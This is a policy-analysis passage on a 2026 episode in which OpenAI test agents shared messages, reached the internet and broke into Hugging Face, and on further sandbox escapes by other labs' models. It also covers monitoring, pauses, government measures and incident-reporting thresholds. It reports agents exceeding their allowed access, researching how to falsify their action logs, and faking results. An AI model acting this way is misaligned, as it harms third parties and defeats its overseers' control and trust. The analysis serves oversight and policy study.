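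Some of the 898 tasks were impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. They found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet and looked for ways to cheat.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many already had the code they needed but believed OpenAI would check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could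 not have improved their scores.

The table gives the main dates.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents passing messages and using the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI begins a security response after agents cause an outage, then repairs the system and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
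| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face caught the intruders before OpenAI knew they were its own agents. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after one of its teams saw the first signs. The people who handled the outage in early July did not understand what that team had noticed, so they fixed the damage and let testing continue. NASA similarly replaced broken tiles after foam strikes without fixing the cause.

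OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The company later found that the version in use by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### The damage and the outside investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI adds that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data to a public page. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research systems, though not of any customer data.

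Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source. After OpenAI came forward, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

The attack fits Rohin Shah's description of a moderate warning, comparable to a crime, fairly well. It is also relevant to Evan Hubinger's argument that very similar AI systems might all wait and act together at the best moment. These agents did act together, and METR found that they researched ways to falsify the records of their actions. But some refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". The agents also did not wait until they could succeed, but they were trying to pass a test, so this is little evidence of how a system with a larger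 aim would behave.

METR's investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which excluded the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents, and the AI agents they relied on to analyse them were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

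METR also acknowledges that, while editing the report, it was aware that criticism might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island did not need the plant owner's consent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and examine their training data.

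### Other break-ins

The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) describes an earlier incident, in May, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had failed to disclose the incident.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

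Agents that OpenAI had set to search American government websites also went beyond their instructions over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that some found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Others copied public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

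Other developers had similar problems. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, says that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs in July and August and found three cases in which its Claude models had escaped and reached real computers on the internet because someone had set up the test environment wrongly. Two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organization's system after a similar mistake by an outside testing company, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

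Anthropic's figures work out to one escape per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests a year would have about 21 escapes. This estimate is rough at best, because the three escapes shared a cause, and a company that fixes it should have fewer.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look, as it does for chatbots. Anthropic found its three by reviewing old records, so part of the apparent surge in the summer of 2026 came from closer inspection. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, but its count includes milder misbehaviour, such as agents faking their results. Other incidents have probably gone unreported, a concern Senator Andy Kim raised at the Senate hearing on 30 September.

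### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It then let each type of work resume once that work met stricter rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.) The company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

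The Hugging Face attack was only part of the reason for this pause. OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that played no part in the attack, might be capable of extremely dangerous hacking. OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development in that case. OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The company might therefore have paused in August even without the attack.

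Some of the new precautions were expensive. OpenAI began monitoring every test and every reinforcement learning run in which its more capable models used tools, and it estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the computing power those models needed. Staff were supposed to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

These rules were soon tested. On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The monitoring worked much better. According to 北京商报, it raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. The September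 incident was less severe than the July one, but OpenAI detected it in minutes instead of days, which is good evidence that the company had become better at catching its agents.

OpenAI abandoned that training run and on 25 September announced a second pause, covering the training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed this work on 1 October. Under the rules that followed, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no connection to the live internet and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that the company monitors all internal use of its models that involves tools.

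OpenAI adopted all of these measures voluntarily and could drop them. They also slowed its research less than one might expect from the word "pause". Fortune reported in September that in mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building a model that could serve as an "automated research intern".

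OpenAI has argued that voluntary pauses are not enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal for common limits, which developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI argued that developers who hold back alone can lose ground to competitors. It did not specify where the limits should be.

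This externality discourages caution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause costs a company $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a thousand. The pause is worth $1 billion to the world, but if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the pause is worth only $100 million to the company, so it carries on. A rule that made every developer pause would reduce the cost to each, because none would lose customers to a rival that kept going.

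### How other people could protect themselves

A person who stops using ChatGPT is no safer from an agent that OpenAI is testing in its own research systems. Hugging Face was at risk because its computers were on the internet, and would have been even if it had never bought anything from OpenAI. Under the precaution rule, customers therefore have little reason to give up a useful product. They may also have less to fear from the product itself, since in OpenAI's later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack other systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls.

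For this reason, steady use of chatbots after July would not prove that people were indifferent to the attack. Polls could show alarm more directly, but they would need to have asked the same questions before and after the attack, because Americans had other worries about AI at the time. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) mentions widespread, bipartisan local opposition to data centres. Changes in insurance premiums, or in how many firms let agents use their internal systems, would be a better guide to caution among businesses than the number of chatbot users.

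The most useful private precaution is better computer security. Hugging Face closed the gaps that the agents had used, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs, though some may not have. Simple measures can work. Liu reports from the Senate hearing that an attacker used an AI system to try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. But a witness from the security company Dragos warned that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

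Better security in one place can also move the harm elsewhere. Before attacking Hugging Face, an agent had broken into an application on Modal, another cloud platform, and found nothing useful. If Hugging Face had been better protected, the agents might have looked for another target.

The Australian government and two of the companies that Claude reached could not respond to the break-ins because they did not know about them.

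The attack also gave companies a reason to use more AI. Hugging Face first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advised other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, including defence against other AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* had listed this kind of reaction as an obstacle to policy.

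### What governments did

The table lists the main measures that governments and legislators took or proposed. Some of them might have come without the attack.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American "AI Kill Switch" bill | August | Proposed |
| American bill to ban superintelligence | September | Proposed |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Voluntary |
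| EU requests for information | October | Sent under a binding law, with no formal investigation by 6 December |
| Australian restrictions on AI | November | Proposed |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | 30 November | Proposed |

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September and asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical details by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he accused the company of withholding important details from its August report and giving the outside investigators too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

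Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing that Hawley chaired on 30 September. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety company Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents "are our warning shots". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing laws on negligence and defective products might cover damage caused by AI agents, but he expected confusing court decisions and preferred a clearer law. He urged Congress to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure, so that a developer would have to pay even if nobody had been careless.

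Senator Ruben Gallego challenged colleagues who feared losing the AI lead to China. He asked why the Chinese government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the attack. It asked the court to bar the company and its agents from using other people's computers without permission. Such an order would be binding, but OpenAI considers the case baseless.

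President Trump announced the White House accord on the same day. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, along with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The companies were already taking some of the measures it includes. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation.

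That month Trump had also agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stronger measures. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt the development of advanced AI and outlaw systems far more capable than people, and some less capable ones. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The full bill will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it.

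The European Union was better placed to act because it already had a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August, the Act has let the European Commission investigate developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing a Euronews report, explains that the Commission had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

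News reports disagree about whether this amounts to an investigation. In September, The Brussels Times used the word for inquiries into the German website, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) used it for the October requests. But the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests.

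Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to persuade other countries to adopt the Manchester Compact when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until countries have agreed on common principles.

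### Whether the response was adequate

The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but presidents, prime ministers and senators spent the autumn discussing rogue agents. As with the Three Mile Island accident, people were alarmed mostly by what the event suggested about later ones. They also disagreed less than usual about what it meant. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one that "might be the last one we get".

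The Hugging Face breach was not the only cause of the alarm. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10 per cent. Hawley cited both in the letter to OpenAI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for slower development, so some of the political response might have followed from their warnings alone.

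OpenAI's response meets the minimum standard fairly well. The company fixed the faults behind the July attack, made real sacrifices and noticed the next escape within minutes. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered nonessential.

The response does much less to prevent future harm. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon, but its own rules do not restrain whoever runs those models. By early December, none of the measures in the table had placed a new legal duty on any developer.

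OpenAI's success could even make such duties less likely. In the model of a government that waits for visible harm, private precautions kept harm just low enough that the government never acted. If the most careful developers now catch their agents within minutes, legislators will see fewer alarming incidents and have less reason to pass laws that also bind careless developers.

The lack of new laws by December 2026 does not mean that none will come, since four and a half months is a short time to pass a law. The American nuclear industry took about nine months after Three Mile Island to set up its inspection body, and California enacted its law on companion chatbots almost a year after the first lawsuit. Governments acted faster after Chernobyl, but they had existing guidelines to build on, and they had much less to build on for AI agents.

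But waiting for more evidence is risky. Parents' interest in whooping cough faded soon after an outbreak, and legislators may lose interest in rogue agents too. The technology is also moving faster than most legislation. Hobbhahn told the Senate that leading developers might have fully automated AI researchers within two years. A law that took two years, as the ozone treaty did, might come after those systems were in use. The European Commission can act sooner because it can open a case without a new law, and its decision will show whether the AI Act covers escapes during testing.

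## Incident-reporting laws: how much harm must occur before anyone is told

People can respond only to harms they learn about. When an AI agent escapes, its developer is often the first to know and may be the only one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare portal before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

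No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting laws, but each sets a threshold, and companies don't have to disclose incidents below it.

### What the state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The laws contain two definitions that are easy to confuse.

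A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers use this definition when they assess their models and write safety plans.

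A *critical safety incident* is an event that developers must report. The text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists four kinds:

- Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or unauthorized changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
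- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The same four appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill. The final Illinois law closely follows the other two states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

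Companies must report an injury as minor as a broken wrist if a loss of control caused it, and deception can be reportable even if it harms nobody. Press accounts tend to merge the two definitions. For example, Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, wrongly writes that companies must disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage.

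For property damage alone, the reporting threshold is about as high as Booth suggests. An escaped agent that did $900 million of damage without injuring or deceiving anyone would probably not be reportable. But the laws don't specify how much harm counts as a catastrophic risk materializing, so a regulator might argue that a smaller loss from the same kind of attack qualifies.

### One break-in under each law

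Suppose an agent breaks into another company's systems and does $2 million of damage before staff stop it, and nobody gets hurt. The damage is 0.2 per cent of $1 billion, so the developer probably has no duty to report it in any of the three states. That could change if the agent had also deceived its developer, for example by falsifying its logs, and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

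European law is less clear about whether $2 million in property damage would have to be reported. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not specify how much property damage counts as serious.

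Fischer and Presta note that the definition arguably did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. European Commission guidance does include cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. A voluntary code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious breach.

The table also includes the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed.

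| Law | Must the developer report this break-in? | Recipient and usual deadline | Would the public learn of it from the report? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the agent's deception qualifies | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Only through anonymized yearly totals, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Only if the agent's deception qualifies | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Only through anonymized yearly totals, from 2028 |
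| Illinois's SB 315 | Only if the agent's deception qualifies | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | Only through anonymized yearly totals, from 2029 in the May text |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | AI Office, without undue delay | Not necessarily |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably | Attorney general and homeland security division, 72 hours | Not necessarily |

If a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

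The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The difference could matter in a case like OpenAI's, where one team saw warning signs weeks before the company investigated.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and the May text of the Illinois bill does the same. The yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. If an office receives only one or two reports in a year, it may be able to publish very little without identifying the company.

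The victim might not find out either, because the reporting provisions do not require a developer to notify a company whose systems its AI agent broke into. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but only if they know about them. Large developers must also send the states regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. A summary might mention a break-in that fell below the reporting threshold, but the summaries are confidential too.

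### How New York raised its threshold

New York's legislature originally passed a much broader reporting duty, in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows that developers would have had to report any "safety incident". This included four kinds of event, even if they had done no harm, as long as they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- A model doing something on its own that no user had requested.
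- The theft, escape or unauthorized release of a model's weights.
- A critical failure of technical or administrative controls.
- Unauthorized use of a model.

The $2 million break-in would probably have qualified both as unrequested behaviour and as a failure of controls.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amendment, which replaced the original text. Although the amendment lowered the number of casualties in the definition of a catastrophe from 100 to more than 50, it made the duty to report much narrower and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

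Alex Bores, the state representative who sponsored the bill, blamed the changes on lobbying by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that the original version would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack and that the final one let companies hide such events. He was glad that OpenAI had disclosed it, but added, "The law shouldn't give them a choice". Andrews also reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

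Opponents had objected to the bill as a whole. In June 2025 Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said it would only hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad and could harm smaller companies, though Anthropic had not taken an official position.

The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendments as bringing the Act more in line with California's law. With a shared definition, companies don't have to apply two tests to the same event. This is a good reason for New York to match California, but it doesn't show that California chose the right threshold.

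New York could still expand its reporting requirements without passing another law, because the amendment, published by the New York State Senate, lets the new office consider additional ones. California's law requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but the review does not have to consider which incidents developers must report.

### Reporting before harm occurs

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues examined when governments in more than one country should be told about an incident. They drew up eight criteria, based partly on rules in finance and public health, and applied them to ten cases. They found that five cases called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither.

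One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers had opened an exposed Moltbook database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million login tokens. Little harm had occurred, but an attacker could have done a great deal of harm with the tokens.

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. They identify SB 53's rule on deception as the main exception. The SB 53 definition they quote comes from the law's chapter on whistleblowers and counts property damage caused by stolen weights, but the definition that governs incident reports does not. A developer may see someone steal a model's weights but have no way of knowing what the thief does with them, and the people the thief harms may not know about the theft. Waiting for confirmed harm therefore works badly when nobody can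 see both the cause and the result.

They also criticize laws that assess incidents one at a time. If 500 break-ins each did $2 million of damage, the total would be $1 billion, but none would reach California's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe. Banks and other financial companies in the EU, by contrast, have to combine computer incidents that share a cause. One of their reporting thresholds is a loss of €100,000, thousands of times lower than California's threshold.

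The study provides stronger evidence of gaps in the laws than of how well a replacement would work. Gomez and colleagues chose only ten cases, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Nearly all the cases were already notable, so the study can't show how many trivial reports the criteria would produce in ordinary use.

The WHO requires countries to report some diseases before they have done much harm. A country must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza within 24 hours of assessing it. A single case does little harm to a country, but it is a sign that many more could follow. For most other health events, a country must notify the WHO if at least two of these are true: the event is serious, it is unusual, it is likely to spread between countries, and it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

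A similar rule for AI could list a few events that developers must report even when the events cause no damage. The WHO's rule is practical because laboratories can confirm smallpox and real cases of the listed diseases are very rare. An AI agent's unauthorized entry into another organization's computers is also fairly easy to define. "Loss of control" is much vaguer, and companies would probably disagree about what counts.

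### The case for a high threshold

A low reporting threshold can overwhelm the people who read the reports. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, five of which reveal a serious fault, and its staff can investigate 100. If they choose at random, they will find one serious fault every two years on average. If a higher threshold cuts the total to 50 reports but keeps two of those five, they will find two every year.

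This is a good argument for having some threshold, but not necessarily the current one. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no AI break-in had clearly met the states' definition. If an office received no reports, it would find none of the five faults.

The number of reports would depend on what developers had to report. If ten companies each ran a million tests like Anthropic's a year, and models escaped at the rate Anthropic found, there would be about 210 escapes a year. Reviewing them at two days each would take about two full-time staff. If developers had to report every action a model took without being asked, there could be far more reports. The original RAISE Act required evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, which would have excluded most of these actions, but cautious lawyers might have advised companies to report doubtful cases anyway.

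Reports also take engineers' and lawyers' time. If each one cost $20,000, 210 reports would cost $4.2 million a year. They would be worth this if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by at least 0.42 percentage points. Nobody knows whether they would, and that depends on whether officials act on them.

Some harms are continuous, so no single event marks when to report them. Chatbot conversations that worsen a user's mental health occur every week, and Gomez and colleagues point out that a reporting trigger is meaningless if it is always met. They suggest that companies measure the usual rate of such harm and report abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would first have to agree on what to count.

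A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its three escapes by voluntarily reviewing old test records, and a company that expected fines or bad publicity might not review its own. In aviation, investigators reduce this problem by examining near misses without assigning blame.

Acting on early reports is also risky. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that governments may entrench policies that don't work if they respond to AI too soon, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules, and they urge California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A threshold that excludes nearly every incident makes that information harder to get.

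A report that explains how an agent escaped could help someone else attack the same systems. This is a strong reason to keep the details confidential, at least until the company has fixed the fault, but a weaker reason not to tell the government. Other companies may also have the same fault, and confidentiality could keep them from learning about it. California's law allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention other companies.

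## What the cases share and whether they carry over to AI

The table compares the main cases. The private response covers what people, firms and agencies did without being ordered to.

| Case | Severity | Visibility | Who bears the harm | Available precautions | Private response | Collective response and how long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV before 1996 | Nearly always fatal | Hidden for about ten years | Infected people and their partners | Condoms, fewer partners | Mostly modest, with some fatalism | Research spending, then drugs still in use |
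| Measles | Usually mild, sometimes fatal | High in outbreaks, otherwise low | Mostly unvaccinated people | Vaccine | Rose after outbreaks, then faded | School mandates, for over 45 years |
| COVID-19 | Killed under 1% of those infected | Daily death counts | Everyone, especially older people | Distancing, masks, later vaccines | Strong, but eased as deaths fell | Fast emergency response, weak preparation since |
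| Space shuttle faults | Slight damage, then two fatal accidents | Known mainly to NASA and its contractors | Astronauts | Redesign, pausing flights | NASA accepted the damage for years | Inquiries and changes after each accident |
| Three Mile Island | Reactor lost, public almost unharmed | National news | The plant's owner | Better training and inspection | Residents left, industry set up inspections | Stricter regulation, for decades |
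| Chatbots and mental health | Deaths and crises among a few users | News stories and lawsuits | Users | Parental controls, avoiding chatbots | Use grew, companies added safeguards | State laws, in force since late 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Grave for the victim | Images public, makers often anonymous | Mostly women and girls who never used the software | Almost none for victims | Some platforms restricted them | Federal law since May 2025 |
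| False report on a Chinese ship | None, but possibly a war | Secret for months | The crew and American forces | Checking AI-generated intelligence | Unknown | Senators asked for an investigation |
| Hugging Face breach | Little damage | Public within days | Other companies | Computer security, containing agents | OpenAI paused work and tightened its rules | No new legal duty by early December 2026 |

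Severity alone predicts the responses poorly. HIV was the deadliest harm in the table, but many people changed their behaviour only modestly. The Three Mile Island accident hurt almost nobody but changed the nuclear industry. The responses seem to depend more on what the people in charge stood to lose and how burdensome the precaution was for them. A scorched O-ring had almost no consequences for NASA, whereas every owner of a nuclear plant feared losing a reactor.

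Responses also came sooner when outsiders could see the problem. The measles outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 are an exception. They were in the news, but national vaccination coverage still fell. Publicity did little to persuade parents who distrusted the people recommending the vaccine.

Precautions that people had to keep renewing, such as staying at home, tended to fade. School mandates and nuclear inspections lasted because they did not depend on anyone being frightened again. But a permanent institution is not enough if it needs new money every year, as the depleted American stockpile of respirator masks showed.

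Nine cases can't show which of these features matters most, because several tend to occur together. Most of the cases are also famous, so they leave out harms that people fixed too early for anyone to remember. This probably makes the record look worse than it is.

### Harm to users and harm to everyone else

Most of the evidence from disease concerns people protecting themselves, so it applies best to AI harms that fall on users. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that such harms are limited because people won't use a technology that is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Airline passengers, for example, are better off on average for flying, even though some die. By this argument, an unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents mostly harm people who don't use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

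The simple epidemic model fits this argument, because without hidden harm the total could never exceed the burden of everyone always taking the precaution.

Garfinkel's argument is weaker when users don't know about the danger. HIV spread for years among people who had never heard of it, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot may not realize that long conversations can go wrong. Still, evidence about condoms and vaccines is a reasonable guide to how people might respond to dangerous chatbots, though a poor one for escaped agents, because the people those agents harm may never have chosen to use AI.

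Garfinkel was less worried about accidents than about technology that does great harm when it works as intended. He argued that everyone has some incentive to prevent accidents, so engineers should eventually make the technology safer, unless an early accident leaves nobody able to do so. A critic replied that competition can outweigh this incentive. During the Cold War, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air despite the danger of a crash, and in 1968 one crashed in Greenland. Denmark had declared itself free of nuclear weapons but could not stop the flights.

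Garfinkel accepted that this can happen, but only if the technology offers its users large benefits at little risk to themselves, greatly endangers other people, and becomes safer only slowly. AI agents in 2026 seem to meet the first condition, since OpenAI's agents were valuable to the company and did most of their damage outside it. It is less clear whether they meet the other two. OpenAI caught the September escape within minutes, which suggests that at least one kind of safety can improve quickly.

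AI also changes much faster than most diseases. Measles is about as dangerous to an unvaccinated child now as it was in 1990, so parents can learn from one outbreak what to expect from the next. The agents that escape next year will probably be more capable than this year's. If the damage per incident doubled every year, a firm that based its spending on last year's damage would always spend half of what it should.

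### When added safety leads developers to take more risk

Developers control most of the precautions against escaped agents. Risk compensation may lead developers to build more dangerous systems as AI becomes safer to build. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) modelled this choice for a single developer.

Let *S* be the amount of safety work. Let *C* be the AI's capability, or how widely the developer deploys it, measured so that each extra unit is worth 1 to the developer. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The developer gets 0 if there is a catastrophe and *C* + *k* if there is not, where *k* is how much better it is to live without AI than to suffer the catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximize

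e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

A little more capability raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first at a rate of 1/*S*. The best choice makes these equal, so

*C* = *S* − *k*,

or zero if *S* is less than *k*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)). If *k* is positive, this chance falls as safety work increases.

The table shows some results when *k* is 1. The last two columns assume that capability can't go above 3, either because of a law or because going further wouldn't benefit the developer.

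| Safety work | Capability with no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability with a limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

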